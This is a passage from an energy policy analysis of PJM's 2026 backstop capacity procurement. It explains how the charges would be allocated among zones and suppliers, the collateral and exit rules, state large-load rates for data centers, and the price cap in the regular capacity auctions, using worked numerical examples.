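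On 9 October, FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A day earlier, the Department of Energy had urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure that serve them (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). PJM can do this only in part, by directing the cost to the places where data centers are growing.

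### From the contracts to a supplier's bill

PJM showed its members how the billing would work in August, with an example of three plants. Prices are in $/MW-day.

| Plant | Backstop contract | Sold in regular auction | Top-up per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 MW at $300 | 1,000 MW at $350 | −$50,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 MW at $600 | 1,000 MW at $500 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 500 MW at $500 | 400 MW at $400 | $40,000 |
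| Total | | | $90,000 |

PJM would add up the top-ups before charging anyone, so a plant's location would not affect who pays for it. A utility in Virginia would pay the same share for a plant in Illinois as for one nearby.

PJM then divides the $90,000 among zones. Some zones contain several areas with their own utilities, and PJM charges each area separately. In the example, Area A is responsible for 450 MW of a 2,000 MW purchase, or 22.5%, so it owes $20,250 a day.

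Next, PJM divides the area's bill among its electricity suppliers, known as load-serving entities. The distribution utility, which owns the local wires and knows which supplier serves each customer, assigns each supplier a number of megawatts, called its Reliability Backstop Obligation. If supplier AA has 400 MW and supplier BB has 50 MW, AA pays $18,000 a day and BB pays $2,250. The utility can update these obligations daily as customers change suppliers.

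A state can protect households at this point by having its regulator tell the utility to assign the obligation only to suppliers of new data centers, and only for that demand. Other customers' suppliers then have no backstop charge to pass on. PJM conceded in the July plan that without state rules, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". If the utility assigns nothing, PJM charges every supplier in the area, including those that serve only households, according to its customers' share of peak demand.

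The supplier also pays the regular capacity charge. Together, the two charges equal the contract price of the new capacity, so a data center would pay that full price if its supplier passed on both.

If the regular price rose above the contract price, the supplier would receive money back. A backstop obligation would therefore also act as insurance against high capacity prices, though few suppliers would have chosen to buy such insurance for 15 years.

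### The July formula

In July, PJM proposed to charge each area according to how much its large loads were expected to grow over two years:

area's share = (large load in summer 2028 − large load in summer 2026) ÷ total growth in all areas

Both numbers came from PJM's January 2026 forecast. The table shows the resulting shares of the 6,831 MW target, from PJM's August presentation. The last column assumes the $230/MW-day top-up used in earlier examples.

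| Area | Growth (MW) | Share | Capacity assigned (MW) | Charge per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEP, Ohio | 2,019 | 22.4% | 1,527 | $128 million |
| Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative | 1,722 | 19.1% | 1,303 | $109 million |
| Commonwealth Edison | 1,173 | 13.0% | 887 | $74 million |
| PPL | 1,085 | 12.0% | 821 | $69 million |
| Dominion Energy's own area | 983 | 10.9% | 743 | $62 million |
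| Rappahannock Electric Cooperative | 674 | 7.5% | 510 | $43 million |
| Eight other areas | 1,377 | 15.2% | 1,041 | $87 million |

The four areas in Dominion's zone would have paid 39% of the total. Fifteen of the 29 areas on PJM's full list had no forecast growth in large loads and would have paid nothing.

Under the formula, an area's share of the cost depends on how much its large load is expected to grow rather than on the total. Dominion's area has by far the most large load, with nearly 5,400 MW forecast for 2028, but PJM expected about 4,400 MW of that to be running by summer 2026. The area's share was therefore half that of AEP's area in Ohio.

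PJM had a reasonable basis for charging these areas. At the 2028/29 multiplier of 0.9401, the 9,033 MW of growth requires about 8,490 MW of unforced capacity, which is more than the shortfall. Without the new large loads, PJM would have bought enough capacity in the July 2026 auction.

An area could reduce its share by showing that new supply would serve its new large loads. In PJM's example, the Rappahannock cooperative covers all of its growth this way, so its share drops to zero. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative covers 130 MW of its 170 MW of growth. The target for the whole region drops to 6,076 MW.

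The other areas also benefit slightly. AEP's share in Ohio rises from 22.4% to 24.5%, but its assigned capacity falls from 1,527 MW to 1,491 MW. Its assigned capacity falls because PJM had assigned each area only about 0.76 MW of the purchase for every megawatt of growth, while an area that supplies itself removes 0.94 MW from the target.

### Who could have paid without causing the shortfall

Under the July plan, an area's share would have stayed the same for all 15 years. If a developer had canceled a data center in spring 2026, after PJM finished its forecast, the project would still have counted toward the area's bill in 2043.

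Households could also have paid in any area where the utility did not assign the obligation. Suppose such an area had a total peak of 10,000 MW and the same $128 million charge as AEP's in Ohio. Spread over all customers, the charge would cost the 3 kW household used in earlier examples about $38 a year.

If a supplier had defaulted on its backstop charges, PJM would have divided the unpaid amount among all the other suppliers that owed them, in every area. A default by a supplier responsible for 10% of the charges would have raised the other suppliers' charges by about 11%.

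Some of those who contributed to the shortage would have paid nothing extra. The January forecast included about 10,500 MW of large load for summer 2026, none of which counted as growth. PJM's board puts plant closures since 2022 at about 15,000 MW, but an area where plants closed would have owed nothing unless it also had new large loads. A data center that opened in 2030 could have relied on the new plants without adding to its area's share.

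No formula can fully solve this problem, because reducing the need for unforced capacity by 6,831 MW would have closed the gap whether the reduction came from old data centers, new ones or air conditioners. The best argument for charging new data centers is that their owners can still respond to the cost, for example by delaying a project or arranging their own supply. This argument is weaker for a data center already under construction in 2026.

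### What FERC decided in September

FERC's order of 29 September, which accepted PJM's plan but suspended it for five months, also set up a paper hearing, in which the parties argue in writing. The hearing covered three subjects, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, a law firm's digest of the commission's orders:

- how PJM would divide the cost;
- what a transmission owner would have to pay to leave PJM;
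- how much collateral load-serving entities would have to post.

FERC opened a second proceeding so that it could act on the hearing's findings. PJM could avoid both the hearing and the second proceeding by filing a new proposal, as FERC invited it to do.

Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, describes cost allocation as the main concern. It was also the part most closely tied to the political promise behind the auction, because PJM could run a sound auction and still leave households paying much of the cost.

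PJM's amendments appear to respond to the objections. PJM stopped relying on a forecast that would be 14 months old when bidding opened, asked for less collateral, and rewrote the exit rules to cover the load-serving entities that pay the charges.

### The October formula

In the filing of 29 October, PJM proposed to measure large-load growth from the actual summer peak in 2026 to the forecast for the 2028/29 delivery year. Distribution utilities would report their firm large-load growth before bidding opens in March 2027. In simplified form:

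zone's share = (firm large load for 2028/29 − large load at the 2026 peak) ÷ total growth in all zones

This example compares the two formulas for three invented zones. North has many data centers, and more of them were running in summer 2026 than PJM had forecast. In Central, a developer has canceled a 600 MW project since January. In South, half of a 200 MW project has been delayed until after 2028/29.

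| | North | Central | South | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **July formula** | | | | |
| Large load forecast for 2026 (MW) | 4,000 | 200 | 0 | 4,200 |
| Large load forecast for 2028 (MW) | 5,500 | 1,000 | 200 | 6,700 |
| Growth (MW) | 1,500 | 800 | 200 | 2,500 |
| Share | 60% | 32% | 8% | 100% |
| **October formula** | | | | |
| Actual large load in 2026 (MW) | 4,300 | 200 | 0 | 4,500 |
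| Firm large load for 2028/29 (MW) | 5,500 | 400 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Growth (MW) | 1,200 | 200 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Share | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 100% |

If the top-ups cost $100 million a year, Central would pay $32 million under the July formula, mostly for a data center that no longer exists. Under the October formula it would pay $13.3 million, and North's bill would rise from $60 million to $80 million.

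North might still pay less overall, because PJM also plans to update the purchase target. Large load in 2028 is 700 MW lower in the new numbers than in the old ones, which would lower the target by about 660 MW. If the original target was 1,900 MW and the top-ups shrank in proportion, the top-ups would cost about $65 million and North would pay $52 million of that.

The effect on customers in North depends on the state. If the $80 million falls only on the 1,200 MW of new data centers, a 100 MW data center would owe about $6.7 million a year. If the utility assigns nothing, PJM would spread the bill across all customers. Assuming a total peak of 12,000 MW in North, a 3 kW household would then owe $20 a year, and customers other than data centers would pay $43 million of the $80 million. The October formula makes it more likely that the right zone pays, but it can't ensure that the bill goes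 to the right customers within that zone.

The new starting point could matter a lot. At the 2025 peak, large loads in Dominion's zone used 12% more power than PJM had forecast. For 2026, PJM forecast 7,066 MW across the zone's four areas, growing by 3,549 MW by 2028. If demand in 2026 was also 12% above the forecast, the growth would be only about 2,700 MW, almost a quarter less. Much of the cost would then move to other zones, because the formula would in effect leave out data centers that opened earlier than expected.

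Nobody can change the 2026 peak now, but utilities still supply the other number, and the charge gives them a reason to keep it low. In a February working paper, PJM (2026) suggested that it could give utilities even more control by setting an initial quantity and letting them or suppliers replace it with the amount they wanted. Under the October plan, however, PJM would still calculate the target from the regional shortfall.

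### Collateral

A supplier that signs up customers for a year or two would owe backstop charges for as long as it served them, under contracts that last until 2043. To guard against a supplier failing, PJM in July asked each load-serving entity to post $1.5 million in cash or bank letters of credit for every megawatt of its obligation.

In PJM's example, a supplier with a 100 MW obligation would post $150 million. PJM would start to release the money only in the ninth year, when the remaining payments fell below that amount. PJM calculated those payments at the full $555/MW-day, or $20.3 million a year, as if the regular auctions paid the plants nothing.

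At a regular price of $325, the same supplier would expect to pay $8.4 million a year, or $126 million over 15 years, which is less than the security PJM was asking for. A developer bidding at $555 posts about $122,000 per megawatt, less than a tenth as much.

This would have been hardest on competitive suppliers, which usually have fewer assets than a utility. For example, if the utility assigned no obligations, PJM's August rules would have made a supplier with 5% of the demand in AEP's Ohio area and no data center customers responsible for about 76 MW. The supplier would have had to post $115 million against an expected charge of $6.4 million a year. Such a supplier might have stopped serving the area, leaving households with less choice.

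The rule would also have made it harder to change suppliers. When a customer moved, the old supplier would have remained responsible until the new one posted collateral and the old one's bills were paid. A data center could have switched only to a supplier with enough spare credit to take on its obligation.

In October, PJM proposed a lower uniform rate and revised payment terms to give its members more flexibility. Lower collateral makes it easier for suppliers to stay in business but leaves less money to cover a default. If PJM keeps the July rule on defaults, the other suppliers that pay backstop charges would carry the risk of a shortfall. Howland reported that the consultancy ICF judged that the revised plan reduces the risks for utilities.

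### Leaving PJM

A 15-year charge gives utilities a reason to leave PJM, and Governor Shapiro had already threatened to take Pennsylvania out. Under PJM's July plan, a transmission owner (a company that owns high-voltage lines and puts them under PJM's control) would have to pay off the rest of any backstop charge assigned to its territory before leaving. PJM cited a 2008 FERC decision that a departing transmission owner must pay for capacity already bought for its customers.

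A territory responsible for 1,000 MW with ten years left on the contracts would owe about $2 billion if PJM valued them at the full $555/MW-day. PJM would give the money to the remaining new large loads, which would otherwise pay more to support the same plants.

If a departing territory instead had more backstop generation than demand, the transmission owner would, under the plan, pay to keep the plants connected electronically to PJM's market, provided PJM wanted them and the connection was possible. Otherwise, the owner would have to pay the remaining value of the plants' contracts or take over the contracts itself.

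One difficulty with this approach is that, in states where customers choose their supplier, the transmission owner is often not the company that buys the power and pays PJM for capacity. The October filing instead addresses load-serving entities, which would remain responsible for their backstop charges until the contracts end, even if they leave PJM.

### The two ways to opt out

Besides excluding utilities that stay outside the regular auctions, PJM's July plan contained two narrower exemptions, one of which PJM has since removed.

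**Municipal utilities and cooperatives.** States don't regulate the rates of many city-owned utilities and cooperatives. PJM's board agreed to let such a utility opt out if it could document that it had no way to pass the cost on to its large loads. The utility also needed written support from the large load, the governor, and the body that regulates its rates. A data center would have little reason to oppose its own exemption, so the governor and the regulator were the main checks on opting out.

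The opt-out could have been a large exception. Three cooperatives in Dominion's zone account for 28% of the forecast growth in PJM's July table, although they could have opted out only if the state did not regulate their rates. PJM would have reduced its purchase to match the exempt load, so other areas would not have paid for that load directly. But the data centers would still have connected, leaving the region shorter of capacity.

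The October filing removes this opt-out. The change is fairer to other areas but does not solve the original problem. A city-owned utility that has promised a data center a fixed rate may now have to recover the charge from its other customers.

**Peak shaving.** An area can still opt out for demand covered by a program that cuts electricity use at peak times. State law must require the program, and PJM must be able to reflect it in the forecast. In July, a plan in place for the 2028/29 delivery year was enough, but PJM now wants one that lasts at least five years.

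The longer minimum makes it harder for an area to avoid a long charge by running a short program, but the charge still lasts longer than the minimum. An area could end its program in 2033 and need more capacity again, while other areas kept paying for the backstop plants for another ten years.

### If a data center closes in year four

Suppose a data center with a 300 MW backstop obligation closes at the start of the fourth delivery year, in June 2031. At a top-up of $230/MW-day, its supplier had been paying about $25 million a year. The contracts have 12 years left, so about $300 million remains to be paid.

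The power plants would still receive their top-ups as long as they delivered their capacity. The July plan also fixed the area's share for the full 15 years, and PJM listed no change to that among its October amendments. Other areas would therefore take on none of the cost unless a supplier defaulted.

Within the area, the distribution utility would have to decide what to do with the obligation. Because PJM divides the area's bill in proportion to the reported megawatts, removing a closed data center from the list raises the charge for everyone still on it. In PJM's August example, suppliers AA and BB had obligations of 400 MW and 50 MW. If AA's entire obligation came from one data center and that data center closed, BB would have to pay the full $20,250 a day, nine times as much as before. If BB's data center then closed too, and the utility assigned no new obligations, PJM would charge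 all customers in the area.

The same applies to a data center that never opens. The October formula would drop a project canceled before the utility reports its numbers, but it could still count one canceled a month later. The supplier expected to serve that later project may have no customer to bill, and perhaps no contract with anyone.

A fast-growing area can handle this more easily because the utility can assign the obligation to the next data center that opens. Areas with only one or two large projects are the most exposed. In PJM's July table, the Baltimore area had 25 MW of growth, which could easily come from a single customer, although the amount at stake would also be small.

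Collateral would not protect the remaining customers if a data center closed. It covers a supplier's failure to pay, but a supplier that loses its data center customer may no longer owe anything once the utility reassigns the obligation. Customers would need a separate commitment from the data center, such as an exit fee or a minimum payment in its retail rate or contract, which the White House pledge alone would not provide.

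### How the plan fits what the parties wanted

Consumer advocates asked PJM early on to do more than divide the cost by zone. In February comments published by PJM, Maryland's Office of People's Counsel asked that charging data centers be one of the procurement's stated goals. In June the Pennsylvania consumer advocate, the Illinois Citizens Utility Board and a coalition of industrial customers wrote to PJM about helping states allocate the cost. PJM has answered that it can supply the data but the states must decide. That position is legally sound, but it leaves households exposed to the cost wherever a state is slow to act.

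The October formula would treat data center companies more fairly in one respect, because they would be less likely to share the cost of a neighbor's canceled project. They would still share the cost if the neighbor closed later, and even a company willing to pay its own costs might object to that. The only sure way to avoid sharing the cost is to arrange new supply before the auction.

The market monitor wants large data centers to bring new generation or be the first to lose power, and would prefer little or no shared cost. But FERC's October decision on curtailment makes it harder for PJM to require that data centers lose power first, so for now PJM has to rely more on the backstop charge.

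FERC had not ruled on the amended filing by late November 2026. It normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, so a decision would be due by about 28 December. If FERC rejects the amendments, PJM would probably be left with its July rules, which are due to come out of suspension around the end of February with the three disputed parts still unsettled.

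## How states pass the cost on to data centers

According to the National Governors Association, the governors agreed to have state regulators create rate classes for large loads, so that a supplier billed by PJM could recover the money from data centers. A rate class is a group of customers who pay the same rates. Without a separate class for large loads, nearby customers share the charge.

State regulators were approving special rates for large loads before the White House got involved. They approved 29 in 2025, compared with 14 from 2018 to 2024, according to a Smart Electric Power Alliance count cited by Utility Dive. But the best-known examples in PJM were mainly meant to keep other customers from paying for unneeded power lines, while the governors' promise was about power plants.

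### What a large-load rate contains

A utility that builds lines and a substation for a data center usually recovers the cost over many years of bills. If the data center closes early, or uses much less power than it asked for, other customers pay what is left. A large-load rate shifts that risk to the data center through several terms:

- a size threshold, which determines who has to take the rate;
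- a minimum bill, owed even if the customer uses no power;
- a minimum contract length;
- collateral;
- an exit fee for leaving early.

Virginia has created a new class, GS-5, for Dominion Energy's largest customers. Under it, certain large customers must pay for at least 85% of the distribution and transmission demand they contracted for and at least 60% of the generation demand, according to Virginian Review's *SCC creates new class for large-scale energy users* (2025).

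Suppose that a data center contracts for 100 MW and that wires and generation each cost $10 per kW a month. These prices are invented, and the energy itself would cost extra.

| Actual demand | Wires billed | Generation billed | Monthly bill | Bill without minimums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 MW | 90 MW | 90 MW | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| 50 MW | 85 MW | 60 MW | $1.45 million | $1.0 million |
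| 0 MW | 85 MW | 60 MW | $1.45 million | $0 |

The minimums make no difference to a data center that uses most of the power it requested, but one that never opens would owe $17.4 million a year.

### Ohio's rule covers only the wires

AEP Ohio has the largest share of the backstop charge of any utility under PJM's July formula. It stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio while it studied the limits of its grid, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*. In May 2024 it asked for a special data center rate. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved one on 9 July 2025 and told AEP Ohio to lift the moratorium as soon as possible, according to the commission's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025).

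The table compares Ohio's main terms with Virginia's. The Ohio terms come from the law firm Vorys and Power Magazine, and the length of the Virginia contract comes from Citizen Portal's account of a legislative hearing.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion's GS-5 class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers covered | New data centers above 25 MW, and expansions of that size | Customers of 25 MW or more |
| Start | July 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
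| Minimum bill, wires | Up to 85% of contracted demand | 85% |
| Minimum bill, generation | None | 60% |
| Contract length | 8 years after a ramp-up of up to 4 years | 14 years |
| Leaving early | Allowed 5 years after the ramp-up, for 36 months of minimum charges | Exit fee |

AEP Ohio's previous minimum was 65%. The new minimum is at most 85%, because smaller data centers get easier terms on what AEP calls a sliding scale.

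At the hypothetical price of $10 per kW, a 100 MW data center in Ohio would owe at least $850,000 a month for wires, and its exit fee would be $30.6 million. If it left as soon as the rules allowed, it would have three years left on its contract, so the fee would equal its remaining minimum bills and leaving would save it nothing compared with sitting idle.

Vorys reports that data centers face the stricter collateral rules unless they have high credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the required collateral. The rules are reasonable protection against default, but they favor the largest technology companies over smaller developers.

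None of these payments is for power plants. The settlement behind the rate describes the rate as focused on "the retail impacts of major transmission investment", and AEP Ohio must set exit fees aside so that it doesn't recover the same transmission costs twice. Under PJM's July figures, a new 100 MW data center in AEP's Ohio area would have been responsible for about 76 MW of the backstop purchase. At a top-up of $230/MW-day, that comes to $6.4 million a year, none of which the minimum bill guarantees.

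### Virginia's rule includes generation

Dominion owns power plants and sells their output to its retail customers, so Virginia's regulator could include generation in the minimum bill. The regulator created the GS-5 class in November 2025, two months before the governors signed the Statement. In the same order, it gave Dominion a substantial rate increase, though much less than the company had asked for, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025).

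The minimum bill determines what a data center owes if it uses less power than it contracted for. The regulator decides separately how to divide Dominion's total generation costs among data centers, households and other customers. *The Path to Affordable Power* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Clean Virginia, argues that Dominion's current method charges households too much. According to Citizen Portal, the regulator has told Dominion to propose alternatives in its 2027 rate review.

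State senator Louise Lucas's Senate Bill 253 is more direct. It would require Dominion to ask for permission to charge GS-5 customers the full net cost of capacity it buys in PJM's auctions from 1 January 2027, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026). Of these rules, it comes closest to what the governors promised, but lawyers could argue over whether "capacity auction" costs include the backstop charge, which PJM would bill separately.

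GS-5 also covers only part of Virginia. It applies in Dominion's own area, which accounted for little more than a quarter of the Dominion zone's share of the backstop charge in PJM's July table. Most of the rest belonged to electric cooperatives, which set their own rates and would need their own rules.

The contracts in both states may also be too short. If a data center started service in June 2028, its commitment would last until 2040 in Ohio and 2042 in Virginia, but the backstop contracts run until the end of May 2043.

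### Pennsylvania has guidance but few binding rules

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission approved a model rate in April 2026. Its order, *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026), applies to customers with loads of at least 50 MW, or at least 100 MW for a group of related loads. The consumer advocate wanted a threshold of 25 MW for larger utilities. The utilities PPL and FirstEnergy asked for 200 MW, partly to avoid covering ordinary factories.

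Utility Dive reported that the model is non-binding. It recommends that utilities charge a large customer for any grid upgrade they would not have needed without that customer, even if others benefit too. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, said Pennsylvania might be the first state to push for payment up front. Upfront payment offers better protection than a minimum bill because the utility has the money before it builds anything. But the group warned that it can be technically difficult to work out which customer made an upgrade necessary.

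In its comments on the model, PPL argued that rates from Indiana and West Virginia were a poor guide for Pennsylvania. Utilities in those states build power plants for their new customers, so they risk being left with unneeded plants as well as unneeded lines. PPL was right about its own risk, but PJM's backstop procurement would put part of the generation risk back on PPL's customers, who could have to help pay for plants for up to 15 years.

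Some binding rules followed. In June the commission approved a settlement that requires PPL's large customers to pay for the new infrastructure they need (PennFuture, *Pennsylvania Environmental Groups Help Secure Rate Protections for Pennsylvanians*, 2026). A July law requires data centers to report their energy use each year (DiGangi, *Pennsylvania data centers face increased oversight under new law*, 2026). In August Governor Shapiro ordered the commission to make sure data centers don't shift costs to others (Altoona Mirror, *PUC given new data center tasks*, 2026).

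In the fall, the commission was still studying who should pay the costs of large computing loads. It voted 5–0 to hold a technical conference on the question, according to *Public Utility Commission Moves to Address Data Center Impacts on Electric Reliability* (Gonzalez, 2026). In November, the state's consumer advocate filed a complaint seeking binding rules that would make data centers pay for grid upgrades and prevent them from causing outages. *PA consumer advocate challenges PPL over data center costs* (Keith, 2026) describes the complaint as a challenge to PPL, which suggests that the advocate did not consider the June settlement sufficient.

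### Where a data center can choose its supplier

According to the Pennsylvania PUC, state law required utilities to separate generation from delivery, and the state now relies on PJM's markets for its power. Ohio, Maryland, New Jersey and Illinois also let customers choose a supplier. In these states, a data center connects through the local utility but can buy its power from another company, at a price regulators don't set. A regulator can require a minimum bill for delivery, but it has little control over a private contract for power.

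PJM's plan partly avoids this problem by letting a regulator assign the backstop obligation to companies that supply new data centers. Such a supplier could try to recover some of the cost from its household customers, but a rival that supplies no data centers could then undercut it, so competition would help keep the cost off households. In Virginia, where Dominion supplies both data centers and households, the regulator has to divide the cost between them itself.

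In competitive states, it is difficult to make the charge last. A data center may have a supply contract for only two or three years, and if the data center closes, its obligation passes to other suppliers. Some data centers may already have fixed-price contracts that leave the supplier to absorb the new charge.

A state could instead have the local utility add the backstop charge to the delivery bill of every new large load and pass the money to suppliers. A data center would then keep paying the charge when it changed suppliers, and regulators could add a minimum bill and an exit fee. This would take longer to set up, and someone could challenge it as an attempt to regulate wholesale costs.

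The Department of Energy believes that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or are canceled would help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). States could use this tracking to identify whom to charge, but they would still need a rule requiring those customers to pay.

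Virginia may have a smaller version of the same problem. Dominion Energy's *Business Rates* page lists the rate schedules open to customers who buy their power elsewhere, and GS-5 is not among them. The page may predate the new class. But if Dominion keeps customers who buy power elsewhere on other schedules, a data center could avoid the generation minimum by changing supplier.

### Maryland, New Jersey and Illinois

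Maryland's Next Generation Energy Act of 2025 requires utilities to propose a separate rate for customers of at least 100 MW that use power steadily. That threshold is four times Ohio's. The utilities covered by the law mostly deliver power rather than generate it, so these rates would protect households mainly from the cost of power lines. The backstop procurement puts little money at stake in at least part of the state, because PJM expected very little large-load growth around Baltimore.

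Illinois has more to lose, because Commonwealth Edison's area around Chicago had the third-largest share of the July charge. To protect ratepayers as Governor Pritzker has demanded, the state's regulator would have to tell Commonwealth Edison how to assign the obligation. It is unclear whether the regulator will do so before the auction.

In New Jersey, even uncertainty about the backstop charge could raise household bills. A company that commits in early 2027 to supply the state's default service for three years has to guess whether it will owe the charge in 2028, and will probably raise its price to cover the risk. If the regulator said early on that households are exempt, suppliers would not need to add that margin, even if the regulator took longer to work out what each data center owes.

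### New governors and the March deadline

Abigail Spanberger succeeded Glenn Youngkin as governor of Virginia soon after the signing, and Mikie Sherrill succeeded Phil Murphy in New Jersey. It is unclear whether either new governor has formally adopted the Statement's promise on rates.

The change of governor matters less in Virginia than it might elsewhere because the legislature chooses the state's utility regulators. Youngkin could not have delivered the promise by himself, and GS-5 does not depend on Spanberger's support. New Jersey's governor has more direct influence because she appoints the members of the state's utility board. Sherrill declared a state of emergency over utility costs on her first day in office, which shows that she considers high bills urgent, but the declaration does not determine who would pay a backstop charge.

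Dominion's territory is the best prepared of the places with large shares of the charge for bidding to open on 1 March 2027. It will have a rate class that includes generation, although the regulator has not yet decided how much of the cost that class should bear. Ohio has binding terms for power lines and could add an instruction on the backstop obligation fairly quickly. Pennsylvania has studied the subject at length, but its main statewide rule is voluntary. Regulators in all three states still need to decide how to treat the backstop charge itself.

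If the March date is missed, regulators could still keep the cost off households. The first winning plants can't earn top-ups before June 2028, so regulators have over a year after the auction to act. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) sets Dominion's base rates through December 2027. A new division of generation costs could therefore take effect in January 2028, five months before the first backstop charges.

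A late rule would be less effective, however. Data centers can reduce the purchase by arranging their own new supply before the auction, but they have little reason to if they expect other customers to share the bill. In May, analysts still found it unclear how states would direct the cost to data centers, according to Energy Central's *PJM Backstops Its Backstop. But Don't Hold Your Breath for Certainty*.

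Exemptions for existing customers also make it harder for states to pass the cost on. Ohio exempts some data centers from its new terms, and Pennsylvania's model applies only to new connections and expansions. PJM counts only firm projects in its forecast for 2028, so many of the data centers in it have probably signed agreements already. To make them pay, a state would need a charge that also applies to existing agreements.

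### Do these rates discourage speculative projects?

A developer that must promise years of minimum payments has less reason to file duplicate requests. AEP Ohio's rate was partly intended to discourage such requests, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*, and early evidence suggests it worked. AEP Ohio said in 2025 that data center requests fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW after the new terms took effect.

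It is harder to say how many of the missing projects were speculative. Some developers may have had real plans but lacked the money for collateral, and others may have moved to a utility with easier terms. Comparing requests at neighboring utilities would help separate these explanations, because canceled duplicates should disappear without causing a rise in requests elsewhere.

The recent drop in utilities' forecasts across PJM does not settle the question either, because PJM's stricter tests for counting projects also applied to utilities without a special rate.

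Critics of the Ohio rate think it will also discourage good projects. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a policy brief from a free-market think tank, argues that the minimum bill, 12-year contracts and exit penalties could drive data centers to other states. Based on signed agreements, Ohio's data center demand could grow from roughly 600 MW to 3,700 MW by 2030, according to the brief. AEP's Ohio area still had the largest growth of any area in PJM's July table, which used a forecast made six months after the rate took effect. So far there is little sign that data centers are going elsewhere, although those that signed before July 2025 may account for much of that growth.

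### The objection that the rates discriminate

Utility regulators generally have to treat similar customers alike. Data center companies argue that a 100 MW data center and a 100 MW steel mill need much the same power lines, so a rate that applies only to the data center is unfair. The National Law Review reported that panelists at a 2025 Pennsylvania hearing urged the commission not to create a data center class and to rely instead on cost-of-service studies. These studies estimate the costs each group of customers causes.

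In the Ohio case, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition proposed a rival settlement, joined by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association Energy Group and an association of retail power suppliers. AEP Ohio's version had the backing of Walmart, an industrial group called the Ohio Energy Group, the commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel. The Counsel says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the rival settlement would have shifted more costs onto households.

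Ohio's regulator justified the separate treatment on the grounds that AEP Ohio had to build a large amount of transmission for unprecedented data center growth, and other customers would pay for the unused lines if data centers used less power than expected. This is a good reason for stricter terms, but it applies equally to a large factory that might not open. Singling out data centers requires evidence that they are more likely to overstate their needs, and the fall in AEP Ohio's requests is some evidence of that.

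Virginia and Pennsylvania mostly avoid the objection by defining large customers by size. The Data Center Coalition welcomed Pennsylvania's framework as "end-use-neutral" in a statement to Utility Dive. But a neutral rule also covers manufacturers, which is why FirstEnergy wanted a higher threshold. Raising the threshold to exempt them also exempts smaller data centers and gives developers a reason to split a large project into several small ones.

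The objection will be harder to answer for the backstop charge than for a new power line. An engineer can often identify the customer a line was built for, but every customer in PJM uses the same pool of capacity. A state that charges only new large loads would have to show that those loads made the purchase necessary. PJM's July figures support that case, and the updated forecasts in spring 2027, when PJM sets the final target, will show whether it still holds.

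## The cap on prices in the regular capacity auctions

The White House and the governors also asked PJM to limit what it pays existing power plants by keeping a temporary cap on prices in the regular auctions. Far more money depends on this cap than on the backstop charge, because the cap applies to nearly all the capacity PJM buys.

### Where the cap came from

After the July 2024 auction raised capacity prices about ninefold, Governor Shapiro filed a complaint with FERC, arguing that PJM's maximum price for the next auctions was too high. He and PJM settled in January 2025. PJM filed the new limits in February, and FERC approved them in April. The change lowered the maximum for the 2026/27 and 2027/28 delivery years from about $500/MW-day to about $325 and set a minimum of about $175, according to Troutman Energy Report. FERC expected this price collar to make prices less volatile.

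The floor gave plant owners some protection in return for the cap. It was about six times the 2024/25 price, but every auction held with the cap and floor in place has cleared well above it.

PJM defines the collar by a plant's full size, with a cap of $256.75 per MW-day and a floor of $138.25. It then divides both by the reliability rating of a reference plant. The caps in the first three auctions imply ratings of 78%, 77% and 79%:

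- 2026/27: $256.75 ÷ 0.78 = $329.17
- 2027/28: $256.75 ÷ 0.77 = $333.44
- 2028/29: $256.75 ÷ 0.79 = $325.00

The cap therefore rises when PJM considers the reference plant less reliable, which leaves the most its owner can earn unchanged.

### How a cap and floor change the result

The table applies the collar to the demand curve for the July 2026 auction. The curve's maximum was about $555.

| Supply as a share of the requirement | Price on the full curve | Price with the collar |
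| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% or less | $555 | $325 |
| 100% | $444 | $325 |
| 101.5% | $277 | $277 |
| 103% | $185 | $185 |
| 104% | $123 | $175 |
| 106% | $0 | $175 |

With the collar, the price changes only when supply is between about 101.1% and 103.2% of the requirement, a range of roughly 3,000 MW. An auction that barely meets the requirement produces the same price as one that falls thousands of megawatts short. PJM bought almost exactly what it needed for 2026/27 and was 6,831 MW short for 2028/29, yet the price for 2028/29 was $4 lower. Investors can see the size of the shortage in PJM's reports, but they aren't paid more when it is larger.

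The collar also affects which plants PJM accepts. PJM rejects any offer above the cap and accepts every offer below the floor, so in a surplus it could buy more capacity than the full curve calls for.

### How much the cap has saved

After each auction, PJM reran it with the same offers but no price collar. The results below come from PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report*, its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) and its July 2026 report.

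| Delivery year | Actual price | Estimated price without the collar | Extra cost without the collar | Extra capacity without the collar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $2.9 billion | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $9.9 billion | 793 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $13.3 billion | 77 MW |

For 2027/28, Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* (2026) gives a slightly lower uncapped price of $523.

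The first year's saving is simple to check, because PJM would have bought the same capacity either way:

($388.57 − $329.17) × 134,205 MW × 365 = $2.9 billion

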